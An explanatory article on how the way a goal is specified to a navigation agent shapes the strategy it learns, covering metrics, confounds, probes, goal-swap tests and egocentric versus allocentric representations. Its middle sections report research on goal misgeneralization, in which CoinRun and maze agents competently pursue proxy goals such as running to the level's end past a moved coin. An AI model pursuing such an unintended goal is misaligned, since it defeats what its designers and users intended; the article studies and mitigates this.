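# How the way a goal is specified shapes the strategy an agent learns

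## What a goal format is and how to test its effect

In machine learning, an agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as the software that drives a robot through a building or controls a character in a computer game. The goal format is the way its designers convey what it should achieve. They can give it coordinates, name a category of object, show it a photograph or write it a sentence. They can also leave the goal unstated and only reward the right behaviour during training. Agents with different goal formats can do equally well on what looks like the same task but have learned to solve it in different ways, and the difference may stay hidden until something in their surroundings changes. It is hard to establish how much of the difference comes from the format itself, because changing the format usually changes other things too.

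### Policies and goals

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In most of the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights.

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action. The training algorithm changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, the objective given in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) points out that the agent receives rewards but has no access to the function that computes them. If a robot receives a reward when it reaches a mug on a kitchen counter, it can't tell from that number whether the reward was for reaching the mug or the counter.

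Imitation learning replaces trial and error with demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another program doing the task. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to output the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation.

A policy for one fixed task gives the probability of an action a in view of an observation o, written π(a | o). A goal-conditioned policy has the goal g as a further input:

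π(a | o, g)

*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) writes the goal-conditioned policy π(a | o, g) with the whole history of observations and actions in place of o, because a robot in a building rarely sees everything it needs at once. For example, the policy of a robot at a doorway with the goal "mug" might give "forward" a probability of 0.7, "left" 0.2 and "right" 0.1. If the goal changes to "towel" and towels lie elsewhere, these probabilities should change even though the camera image is the same. If they never change with the goal, π(a | o, g) equals π(a | o) and the goal input has no effect. Either kind of training can produce a goal-conditioned policy. When the policy is trained by cloning, as *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) describes for robot arms, each recorded situation is paired with the goal the demonstrator was pursuing.

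Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact representation that the agent receives, paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. A clean experiment on goal formats would change the representation and keep the achievement function fixed. A reward-only agent receives no such representation. The achievement function shapes its training through the reward, and at run time the agent has only its observations and weights.

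### The five formats

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, distinguished the kind of target a robot must reach (a point, an object or an area) from the way the target is specified, and noted that an image or a sentence can specify any of these. Ieong and Tang (2025), in *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation*, formally define a point goal as a pair of numbers (Δx, Δy), an object goal as one item from a list of categories, and an image goal as a picture.

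Coordinates tell the agent where to go but not how to get there. Finding a route is trivial in an empty hall, as Anderson and colleagues remark, but in a cluttered building the straight line runs into walls. The agent also has to keep track of its own position to use the coordinates. Outdoors, errors in the map or in localization can move the target point into a traffic lane or a flower bed. *ABot-N1* (2026), a report on a recent navigation model, lists this problem among the main obstacles to deployment.

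A category specifies what to look for but not where to look. To find a refrigerator, the agent must have learned what refrigerators look like and which rooms they are usually in, and then it has to search. If there are several refrigerators, the category doesn't specify which one the user meant.

An agent given a photograph as its goal has to match the photograph to what it sees, even when it sees the pictured place or object from a different angle or distance. Somebody must also have taken a suitable picture beforehand. Batra and colleagues add that a picture leaves everything outside its frame unspecified.

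An agent given a sentence as its goal has to ground it, which means linking each word to the thing it names in the current camera image. *LangMap* (2026) distinguishes descriptions of a destination, which leave the search to the agent, from step-by-step route instructions, which also constrain the path. *IntentionNav* (2026) specifies the target only through an indirect request, so the agent has to infer the object before it can look for it.

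Reward alone gives the agent nothing at run time. Whatever it pursues, it pursues because of what training left in its weights.

A single goal format can have several goal encodings, which are the different ways of presenting the goal to the network. For example, a position three metres ahead and four to the left can be encoded as the pair (3, 4), as a distance of 5 metres and an angle of 53 degrees, or as a list of distances to landmarks. Format and encoding can be hard to separate. ABot-N1 handles five navigation tasks and receives every goal as a sentence, including the metric offset of a point goal, so the content of a point goal is a coordinate but its format is language.

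### Four mugs in a flat

A small example can be used to measure the differences. A flat is divided into 100 cells, each one metre square. Four of the cells contain a mug, and one of the mugs is the target. The agent has never seen the flat, and every cell is equally likely to hold the target. Information theory measures the information in a message by how much it shrinks the list of candidates. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the list shrinks, and each bit is equivalent to the answer to one yes-or-no question.

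Coordinates rule out 99 of the 100 cells before the agent moves. That is log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits.

The word "mug" rules out no cells at the start, but it later lets the agent ignore a kettle when it sees one. If the agent had started with an inventory of the flat, the word would have narrowed the search from 100 cells to four. That reduction is log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, and specifying which of the four mugs was meant would take another 2 bits. In practice, agents learn that mugs tend to be in kitchens, so the word gives them some information about where to look even in an unfamiliar flat.

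A photograph of the target also leaves all 100 cells possible at the start. If the four mugs look different, it provides those last 2 bits once the agent has mugs to compare. If they are identical, only the photograph's background can help. How much a sentence helps depends on its wording. *Context-Nav* (Jang and Kim, 2026) uses the example "the blue ceramic mug next to the coffee maker, in the kitchen". If the agent has a floor plan on which the kitchen takes up 20 cells, the words "in the kitchen" provide log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, before the first step. Without a floor plan, they provide no information until the agent has found the kitchen. A reward-only agent starts with 0 bits about this flat.

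Now suppose the agent was trained in one flat, where the target mug was always in the same place on the kitchen counter. Each format then has a shortcut, a rule that works in training because of some regularity there and fails when that regularity is gone.

| Format | What the goal rules out before the first step | A shortcut that scores well while the mug stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 99 of 100 cells | Go to the usual cell without using the numbers |
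| Category | No cell, but every object that is not a mug | Go to the counter and stop, mug or no mug |
| Image | No cell, but mugs that look different | Head for the tiles behind the mug in the picture |
| Language | Depends on the wording and on having a floor plan | React to "kitchen" and to nothing else in the sentence |
| Reward only | Nothing | Go to the corner where the reward came |

An agent could succeed with all five by walking to the same cell every time, and no training score can distinguish this rule from the intended policy. Once the mug has moved, the agent will still navigate around the furniture, but to an empty counter. When a reward-only agent does this, researchers call it goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing a goal other than the rewarded one under new conditions. Adding a goal input does not reliably prevent this, because a policy can ignore the goal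 without lowering its training score whenever the scene predicts it. *LangForce* (2026) reports that one robot model trained with its instructions masked succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% with instructions.

### Success rate and path length

Most navigation experiments report two numbers. The first is the success rate, the share of attempts, called episodes, in which the agent meets the task's criterion. Anderson and colleagues recommend that the agent must also signal that it has finished by taking a "done" action, because otherwise an agent that happens to pass the target would count as having found it. They measure distance to the target along the shortest walkable path, so that a target behind a wall does not count as near.

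The other number is SPL, success weighted by path length. Let Sᵢ be 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ the length of the path the agent took. Over N episodes,

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

An agent searches for a mug in two episodes. In the first, the mug is 6 metres away and the agent reaches it after walking 8 metres, which scores 6/8 = 0.75. In the second, the mug is 10 metres away and the agent stops in the wrong room, which scores 0. Its success rate is 50% and its SPL is 0.75/2 = 0.375. A second agent finds both mugs but walks 24 metres and 20 metres, which scores 0.25 and 0.5. Its SPL is also 0.375, but its success rate is 100%. Readers therefore need both numbers to compare the agents, though they can't tell from them why an agent failed or took a detour.

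SPL also puts agents at a disadvantage when their goal format doesn't give the target's location, because it compares their path with the shortest one, which they can't reliably take without knowing where the target is. Suppose the mug is in one of two rooms, each 5 metres from the start in opposite directions. An agent with coordinates can go straight there and score 1. An agent with only the word "mug" will pick the wrong room half the time, walk 15 metres and score 1/3, so its average is (1 + 1/3)/2, about 0.67, however well it searches.

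### What else changes with the format

That lost third is due to a difference in information and would arise for any two messages of unequal content. Such a difference is the most common confound in comparisons of formats. A confound is something that changes along with the factor under study and could explain the result just as well. The other four to watch are the encoding, the training data, the network design and the criterion of success.

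It is difficult to give two goal formats the same information, even for people who set out to do so. *MMGR* (2025), a test of AI models that generate images and video, includes navigation tasks that specify the destination with either a red patch painted on the input image or a verbal description of the same spot. The patch is unambiguous, but where several places fit the description, the annotators had to add floor numbers and landmarks, which the patch does not convey.

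Jang and Kim varied the amount of text while keeping the medium and the rest of the system the same. Their agent scores how well each part of the building matches a text and explores the best-matching parts first. With the category alone as that text, it found the right object in 13.7% of episodes. Adding colour and shape raised this to 16.7%, and the full description, which also included the object's surroundings, raised it to 20.3%. When they replaced the network that compares text with images, the three figures were 15.9%, 17.8% and 16.4%, so the full description was barely better than the category alone. The test set had 359 episodes, which gives each figure a standard error of about two percentage points, so the small differences could easily be chance. The rise from 13.7% to 20.3% is harder to attribute to chance. The benefit of a fuller description evidently depends on the network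 that processes it, so a comparison of "language" with "category" in one system may not hold in another.

Training data and network design tend to change along with the goal format. According to ABot-N1, researchers long studied point goals, object goals and instructions separately, each with its own architecture, goal interface and narrow training set. An agent that takes sentences often contains a network pretrained on text and images from the internet, which an agent given coordinates doesn't need. If the two agents then behave differently in an unfamiliar building, the pretraining is as plausible a cause as the goal format.

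The definition of success can also differ between goal formats. In the benchmark scenarios that Anderson and colleagues drew up for the simulator AI2-THOR, a point-goal agent succeeds if it stops within twice its own width of the target, while an object-goal agent succeeds if the object is in view and within one metre of the camera. Such rules can affect how systems compare. Jang and Kim's agent succeeded in 26.2% of episodes when it could stop up to 1 metre away and take 1,000 steps, but in only 21.2% on the same benchmark when the limits were 0.25 metres and 500 steps. A competing agent trained by reinforcement learning fell from 26.0% to 18.0%. The change in scoring alone widened the gap between the two systems from 0.2 to 3.2 points.

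Two agents with different goal formats therefore almost never face exactly the same task. The useful experiments hold most of these factors constant or vary them one at a time.

### Probes, ablations and goal swaps

Scores show how often an agent succeeds. To find out how, researchers look inside the network or change the conditions.

A probe is a small model trained to read a given fact out of another network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's spread to studies of language networks, in which researchers tested whether they could recover facts such as sentence length from the activity of one layer. For a navigation agent, one would record the activity and the true distance to the goal at every step, train the probe on part of the recordings to predict the distance from the activity, and test it on the rest. High accuracy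 means that the information is there, but *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) warns that a powerful probe may learn to compute the answer itself. The usual check is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those too, its accuracy on the real labels means little.

The other, more serious catch is that information can be present in a network without affecting behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in one of four language models, Qwen3 14B, a probe could often recover which broader category a word belonged to, yet changing the activity along the direction that the method had identified only weakly changed the model's output. This problem is especially relevant to goal formats because the goal is an input. If an agent is given coordinates, a probe can probably read them from its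 network even if the agent ignores them and walks to the usual counter.

An ablation disables part of a network or larger system and measures what the agent can no longer do. Researchers can combine it with a probe by deleting only the information that the probe found in the network's activity, a method called amnesic probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a result from this method showing that how accurately a probe reads a piece of information need not match how much the task depends on it.

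Ablation results can mislead. A damaged network is in a state it never met in training and may fail for that reason, whatever the removed part did. If removing a part has no effect, another part may have taken over its function. The losses from separate ablations also can't be read as each component's share of the performance. Jang and Kim removed four components of their system one at a time, and the success rate fell from 20.3% by 9.7, 9.2, 7.8 and 8.3 points. These losses sum to 35 points, more than the full success rate, because many of the same successes depended on more than one component.

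In a goal-swap test, the experimenter leaves the network unchanged, varies either the goal or the scene while holding the other fixed, and watches which one the agent follows. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for cars controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Each trial consists of two runs from the same starting situation, with two feasible but mutually exclusive instructions, such as turning left and going straight on. A car that always turns left completes half the instructions, so it scores 50 out of 100 when runs are counted separately and 0 when both runs in a pair must succeed. Among the main systems tested in simulation, 93.2% of the successful runs had no successful counterpart under the other instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) applies the same idea to robot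 arms, using new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes.

A completed pair is good evidence, but not proof, that the goal steers the agent. You et al. calculate that a policy that ignores the instruction and picks one of the two manoeuvres at random can complete up to a quarter of the pairs (½ × ½ with even odds). A failed pair is also ambiguous, because the car may have responded to the instruction but lacked the skill to complete the manoeuvre.

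Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse test in *LA4VLA*, keeping the instruction and changing the image. They used a robot policy trained on short movements such as "up" and "down", with 100 cases per condition. With the usual image, 98% of the movements ended on the side that the instruction named. Without an image, 63% did, where chance would give 50%. That drop alone could be due to confusion, since the policy had never worked without an image. But when the image came from a recording of the opposite movement, only 35% ended on the named side. Confusion does not explain a result below chance, which shows that the policy was following the image more often than the instruction.

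A reward-only agent has no goal input to swap, so the experimenter can only change the scene, for example by moving the mug to the bedroom, and see whether the agent goes there or to the kitchen counter.

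## Agents trained on reward alone in CoinRun and a maze

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while dodging obstacles and enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it for the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents. Their agent saw the pixels of the game and had no goal input. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode.

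The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 procedurally generated levels, so it could not rely on memorized button presses. In every training level, the coin was against the wall at the right-hand end. For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still cleared the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

Some coins lie directly in the path, so even an agent that ignored coins would hit a few. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the real coin more often than that, so the coin influenced it slightly.

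Further agents were trained with the coin placed randomly in a growing share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000 levels in which the agent got no reward if it ran past the coin.

"Reach the end" is a loose description of what the agent had learned, which could have been to head for the wall or simply to run right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which supports "run right". The training algorithm also trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come, and its predictions guide the changes to the policy. The critic's values, however, were highest when the character was at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.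 The policy and the critic learned different proxies (goals that coincide with the intended one in training), even though they shared most of their network and learned from the same rewards.

### Competence in the wrong direction

An agent that falls into the first pit also misses the coin, but that doesn't suggest it was pursuing another goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of the path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward function. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability averaged over fixed rules that link observations to actions without any goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test and, on average over its paths, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

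They tested the definition on hand-built paths in a small grid world. For a path that led efficiently to the square where the goal used to be, −log p was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second (lower means more probable), and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path was goal-directed. For a path that wandered mostly at random, the values were 72 and 69, and the probability was 0.067. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so they judged whether the CoinRun agent was goal-directed by watching its behavior.

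### Cheese, lines and keys

In the first maze experiment, a mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. As the region grew, the mice got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese would be.

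In a second maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so the mouse could not use location as a cue. In the test, it had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designers intended, since training would have rewarded seeking yellow things just as much as seeking lines.

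The third game rewarded the mouse for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the mouse went out of its way to pick up every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the edge of the screen.

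### Why the correct reward was not enough

In specification gaming, an agent exploits a flaw in the reward its designers wrote. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent can learn an unintended goal even when the specification is correct. In CoinRun, for example, the reward was for getting the coin, wherever it lay, so an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on that reward.

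As with the mug on the kitchen counter, the reward could not determine which of the two goals the agent learned, because reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same 10 points on every training level. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever proxy is easier, for instance because it depends on simpler features or, like the keys, provides more frequent feedback.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, extended the argument to training sets in which a few levels do separate the two goals. Suppose these levels make up a share α of the training set, and returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly gets the best possible return on the other levels and at worst zero on the separating ones, so it loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the optimum,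 say within ε of it, so if α ≤ ε, it may stop at the proxy policy. With one separating level in a hundred, a mouse can ignore the cheese and lose at most 0.01 on average.

This proves only that misgeneralization is possible, but it did occur in the experiments, which used three mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. In the third, keys and chests replaced the cheese. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of the levels separated the goals, while 1% was enough to prevent it in the dish maze. Because the threshold varies this much, the 2% figure from CoinRun is not a safe rule of thumb.

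### Inside a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internal activity of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In this network's training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares.

They first ran it in thousands of new mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The network therefore did what its designers wanted more often than not, and "it learned to go to the corner" is a poor summary of its behavior. A statistical model that used only three distances in the maze predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese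 that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to reach it, so the sight of nearby cheese seems to matter in itself.

The network processes the picture of the maze in layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, and each number in a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the picture. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in all. The researchers looked through these channels by eye and found 11 with high values where the cheese was.

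To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the values in the 11 channels with values recorded in another maze and checked the mouse's most probable move at the square where the two routes split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels evidently affect behaviour mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, but they carry some other information too.

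The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single value in one of the channels to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a square of their choice. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese, though squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder targets. They measured the effect as the average probability per step (a geometric mean) that the mouse would walk straight to the chosen square. In small mazes this was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Putting actual cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other cheese-related mechanisms that they had not found.

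The researchers also edited the network's activity to target each goal separately. They recorded the activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was running, which made moves towards the cheese much less likely. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner made moves towards the corner more likely. Applying both edits at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse seek the cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it seek the corner less.

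One network can therefore contain at least two goals, and its surroundings affect how strongly each one influences its behavior. This makes it misleading to ask which goal a reward-only agent learned. The measured rate of misgeneralization depends on the test as well as the agent, and this network would look much more reliable in a test that mostly placed the cheese near the mouse.

Networks can store several goals in different ways even when they are trained on similar games. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network trained on a maze with up to three locks. The agent had to collect the keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) before it could reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, it went for the blue key 93% of the time, even though it could have gone straight to the gem. The same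 channels in the network were active for every target, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer sent the agent to the green key in 94% of trials, while subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in only 52%.

Edits this large have the same weakness as ablations, because they put the network into unfamiliar states. An edit that kept activity within its normal range is more convincing. Setting the activity for some regions of the maze to zero made the agent avoid those regions in every trial, although nothing blocked its way. Most of these results come from a single saved version of one network.

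### Telling the agent its goal

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent what to pursue. The instruction "collect the coin" identifies the goal that the training rewards left ambiguous, at least for a reader who knows English.

In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) trained agents with such sentences on CoinRun and on the cheese and line mazes, then moved or changed the target in the same way. In CoinRun the instruction was always "The goal is to collect the coin." The agents learned by imitating recorded expert runs, not from reward, but the ambiguity was the same because the expert always found the coin at the end of the level. One policy, InstructRL, used a network pretrained on pictures and text to process the instruction and the image together. InstructRL often failed to collect the coin after it was moved.

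The sentence was the same in every training example of a game, so it carried no information. No training example penalized the network for failing to connect the word "coin" with the yellow disc on the screen. A pretrained network may already partly connect them, but it would have learned that in pretraining. Because the sentence never varied, training also does not determine what the agent will do if someone changes it later.

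The experiment shows that a correct instruction, supplied at every step of training and testing, did not reliably prevent the failure. It can't show that the instruction had no effect, because Kim and colleagues did not train the same policy on the same levels without it.

A signal that changed with the scene helped. Kim and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare each frame of the game with the instruction. They gave their policy the sum of the scores still to come instead of the instruction itself. The score tends to rise as the character approaches the coin, wherever the coin is. On the levels with moved coins, this policy reached 63% of the success rate of an expert trained on such levels, and 72% after the researchers adapted CLIP to the game. Both figures were higher than InstructRL's. In the cheese maze, even the better version reached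 only 36%, compared with 75% on the training levels.

The policy achieved the 63% and 72% results only when it was trained to predict the matching score as well as the next action. Without this extra objective, the result was 56% with either version of CLIP, so the policy did not benefit from the better signal.

Kim and colleagues also gave some agents a picture of the goal, taken from the level they were about to play. One of these agents, a version of InstructRL, had more information about the test level than any instruction provided, but it did worse than the CLIP-guided policy in all three games.

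Even an agent with a working goal input can have other goals that the input doesn't control. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger built a simple environment in which they could specify some goals explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no apparent reason for the choice. They suggest that subtle features of the environment act as an unintended goal input, much as nearby cheese did for the mouse.

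### Finding the levels that separate the goals

Varying the training levels addresses the cause directly, but designers have to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin's position was the problem. In a realistic task, nobody may have noticed a similar regularity.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way of finding the decisive levels automatically. It uses regret, the difference between the best return possible on a level θ and the return that the current policy π gets there:

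G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner and, for simplicity, that reaching the cheese by any route gives a return of 1. With the cheese in the corner, the mouse's regret is 1 − 1 = 0. With the cheese elsewhere and off its route, the regret is 1 − 0 = 1. A program that looks for levels with high regret will therefore keep selecting those with the cheese off the mouse's route, even if nothing in the program specifies that the corner matters. As the mouse trains on these levels, ignoring the cheese lowers its training return. The paper proves that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

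In practice, the program stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. When 1% of the corner-maze levels separated the goals, every version of the method produced mice that went to the cheese, whereas training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10%. The strongest version, which also edits stored levels to create similar ones, worked in all three mazes at every nonzero proportion of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

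That version calculated the best possible return exactly by solving each maze, which most real tasks don't allow. The alternative is to estimate it with the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than random sampling in the key maze. The agent rarely scored well on the unusual levels by chance, so the estimate gave no indication that a better score was possible. The approach also needs separating levels, so if the original training set contains none, the edits must be able to create some. The reward must also be correct on those levels.

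When no such levels are available in advance, the missing information has to come from another source, such as the language model used in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024). *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies CoinRun agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. These agents have to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar, which may be difficult when the only visible change from training is the position of a coin they have learned to ignore.

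## A fixed unmarked place or a visible marker

In CoinRun, the coin was a visible object in a fixed place, so an agent could learn to pursue either the object or the place. *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2022) separated the two by training the same network to reach either an unmarked spot that never moved or a red cylinder that moved every 10 trials. Neither version received a goal input, so both were reward-only agents. They differed in whether the camera image showed where the goal was.

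The agent moved around a simulated square room with 2.75-metre sides and walls of different colours. It saw coarse 48 × 12 pixel images that covered 240 degrees. In the guidance task, it started each trial at a random position and had to reach the unmarked spot. It could discover the spot only by receiving the reward there, and then had only the coloured walls to help it find the spot again. Guidance resembles the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims in opaque water until it finds a platform hidden below the surface. In the aiming task, the cylinder stood at the goal. The cylinder moved about 400 times during the 4,000 training trials, so returning to the same place did not work for long.

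In both tasks, the agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step, so shorter paths earned more reward. The network learned to estimate Q(s, a), the expected sum of future rewards if the agent sees image s, takes action a, and then acts as well as it can. Later rewards count slightly less in this sum. The agent chose the action with the highest estimated value, except that during training it chose at random 30% of the time.

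### Turning left or going north

A direction is egocentric if it is relative to the agent's own body, like "left", and allocentric if it is relative to the surroundings, like "north". Vijayabaskaran and Cheng gave the agent a set of actions of each kind. The three egocentric actions were stepping forward, turning 60 degrees left and turning 60 degrees right. The 12 allocentric actions were stepping in any of six compass directions and turning to face any of them. When the agent had both sets, they included four copies of each egocentric action so that random exploration would not favour either set.

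If the unmarked spot is due north of the agent, the best allocentric action is "step north", whichever way the agent is facing. The best egocentric action is "forward" if the agent is facing north and a turn if it is not, so the agent has to learn the right action for each heading. With a visible cylinder, egocentric actions have the advantage. When the cylinder is straight ahead, the best egocentric action is always "forward", but the best allocentric action depends on which way the agent is facing.

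The agents' choices fitted this reasoning. Over 15 runs with both action sets available, they came to prefer allocentric actions in guidance and egocentric actions in aiming. Action penalties may have contributed to the preference in guidance, because an allocentric step needs no turn beforehand, while turning around takes three egocentric actions at −1 each. But penalties can't explain the preference in aiming, where the agents chose the set with the slower turns.

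### Place-like and vector-like units

The last layer before the actions had 50 units. To find out what each one responded to, the researchers recorded its activity at 25 × 25 positions in the room, with the agent facing each of six directions. They looked for units active in a single area covering less than half the room. A unit was place-like if the centre of this area stayed in the same place whichever way the agent faced. These units resemble place cells, neurons in the rat brain that are active when the animal is in a particular place. A unit was vector-like if the centre was always at the same distance and angle from the agent's line of sight. For aiming, the researchers also kept the agent in the middle of the room and moved the cylinder. This could reveal, for example, a unit active whenever the cylinder was a metre to the left.

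Place-like units appeared in guidance and vector-like units in aiming, though both tasks also produced other kinds of units. The place-like units covered the whole room but clustered somewhat around the goal. The entropy of their coverage, which measures how even it is, was 9.035 bits, compared with 9.288 bits for perfectly even coverage.

### Forcing the other set of actions

Next, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng trained agents that had only one set of actions. With either set, agents could learn both tasks. An agent therefore doesn't need to build a map of the room to find an unmarked goal. *Visuospatial navigation from the bottom-up* (2024) likewise argues that simple agents can solve the water maze with egocentric views and learned routes.

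To test generalization, the researchers withheld from training a random 20% of the starting positions in guidance and of the cylinder positions in aiming. They also made each task harder for the action set that suited it less. For guidance, they lengthened the room's sides to 4 and then 5.5 metres. For aiming, they removed the walls and then the point lights, leaving the agent little but the cylinder to steer by.

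| Task | Actions | Learning | Typical units | Withheld positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Allocentric | Slightly better final result | Place-like | Better |
| Guidance | Egocentric | About as fast | No place-like units | Worse, especially in larger rooms |
| Aiming | Egocentric | Much faster | Mostly vector-like | Better, and better still with fewer landmarks |
| Aiming | Allocentric | Slower | Few place-like, far fewer vector-like | Worse, with a sharp fall as landmarks disappeared |

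In guidance, the learning curves showed almost no sign that the two agents had learned different things, and enlarging the room barely changed the curves. The difference appeared only when the agents had to start from withheld positions. These positions were probably not entirely new, since an agent could have crossed them on its way from other starts.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest that the egocentric agent had memorized which action to take for each view. In a larger room, the views differ more and the sequences of actions are longer, so memorizing them helps less when the agent starts from a new position. Their evidence is indirect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, pushes a network towards more general solutions. In the guidance task, more dropout produced more place-like units, up to a rate of 50%. Above that rate, learning became unstable.

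The landmark test in aiming is harder to interpret. The allocentric agent did worse without walls and lights even though its goal was in plain view, which suggests that it was relying on the surroundings. But if the cylinder is straight ahead and nothing in the image shows which way is north, even an ideal agent can't tell which compass direction to take. Part of the drop in performance is therefore due to missing information rather than a poor strategy. The test with larger rooms avoids this problem because the coloured walls remained in view.

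A later review, *A taxonomy of spatial navigation in mammals* (Vijayabaskaran, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), makes generalization the main test of how an agent navigates. It recommends testing agents with new starts, new goals and changes to irrelevant parts of the surroundings, because an agent that appears to approach an object may be repeating a memorized sequence of steps. It also recommends testing for guidance by rotating or shifting all the landmarks together and checking whether the agent's destination moves with them. The 2022 experiments did not include that test, and their only marker was the red cylinder.

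The review also counts behaviour as guidance only if the agent can reach different goal locations, which the 2022 agent could not do without retraining. It had learned which action to take at each place to reach one spot, with no separate record of where that spot was, so if the spot moved, the agent would have to learn new actions throughout the room.

### Adding noise to the units

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng tested which units the agents depended on by adding random noise to one unit at a time, or to all units of one type, and counting how often the agent still reached the goal. In guidance with allocentric actions, noise in place-like units did the most damage, whether it affected one unit or the whole group. In aiming, noise in any single unit was catastrophic, whatever its type. Vector-like units were therefore essential, but no more so than the others. They suggest that the types overlap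 in function, since all of them depend on the agent's own viewpoint.

Adding noise to a unit is a harsher test than switching it off, because noise feeds wrong information to the next layer, whereas switching the unit off only removes information. Another problem with group tests is that larger groups receive more noise in total. *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2026) repeated the group test on a later version of the guidance agent and controlled for the number of units. Disrupting place-like units again had the largest effect.

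### Two differences between the tasks

Guidance and aiming differ both in whether the goal is visible and in whether it moves, and either difference could explain why the agents preferred different actions. A third task, with a cylinder that never moved, would help separate these explanations. If agents trained on it chose allocentric actions, the goal's fixed position would explain the preference. Moving the cylinder after training, as in the CoinRun test, would then show whether the agents followed it or went to its old position.

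Another limitation is that Vijayabaskaran and Cheng equate an agent's strategy with its action set. This makes strategy easy to measure, but it means that an agent with only allocentric actions has an allocentric strategy by definition, even if it has memorized which action to take for every view.

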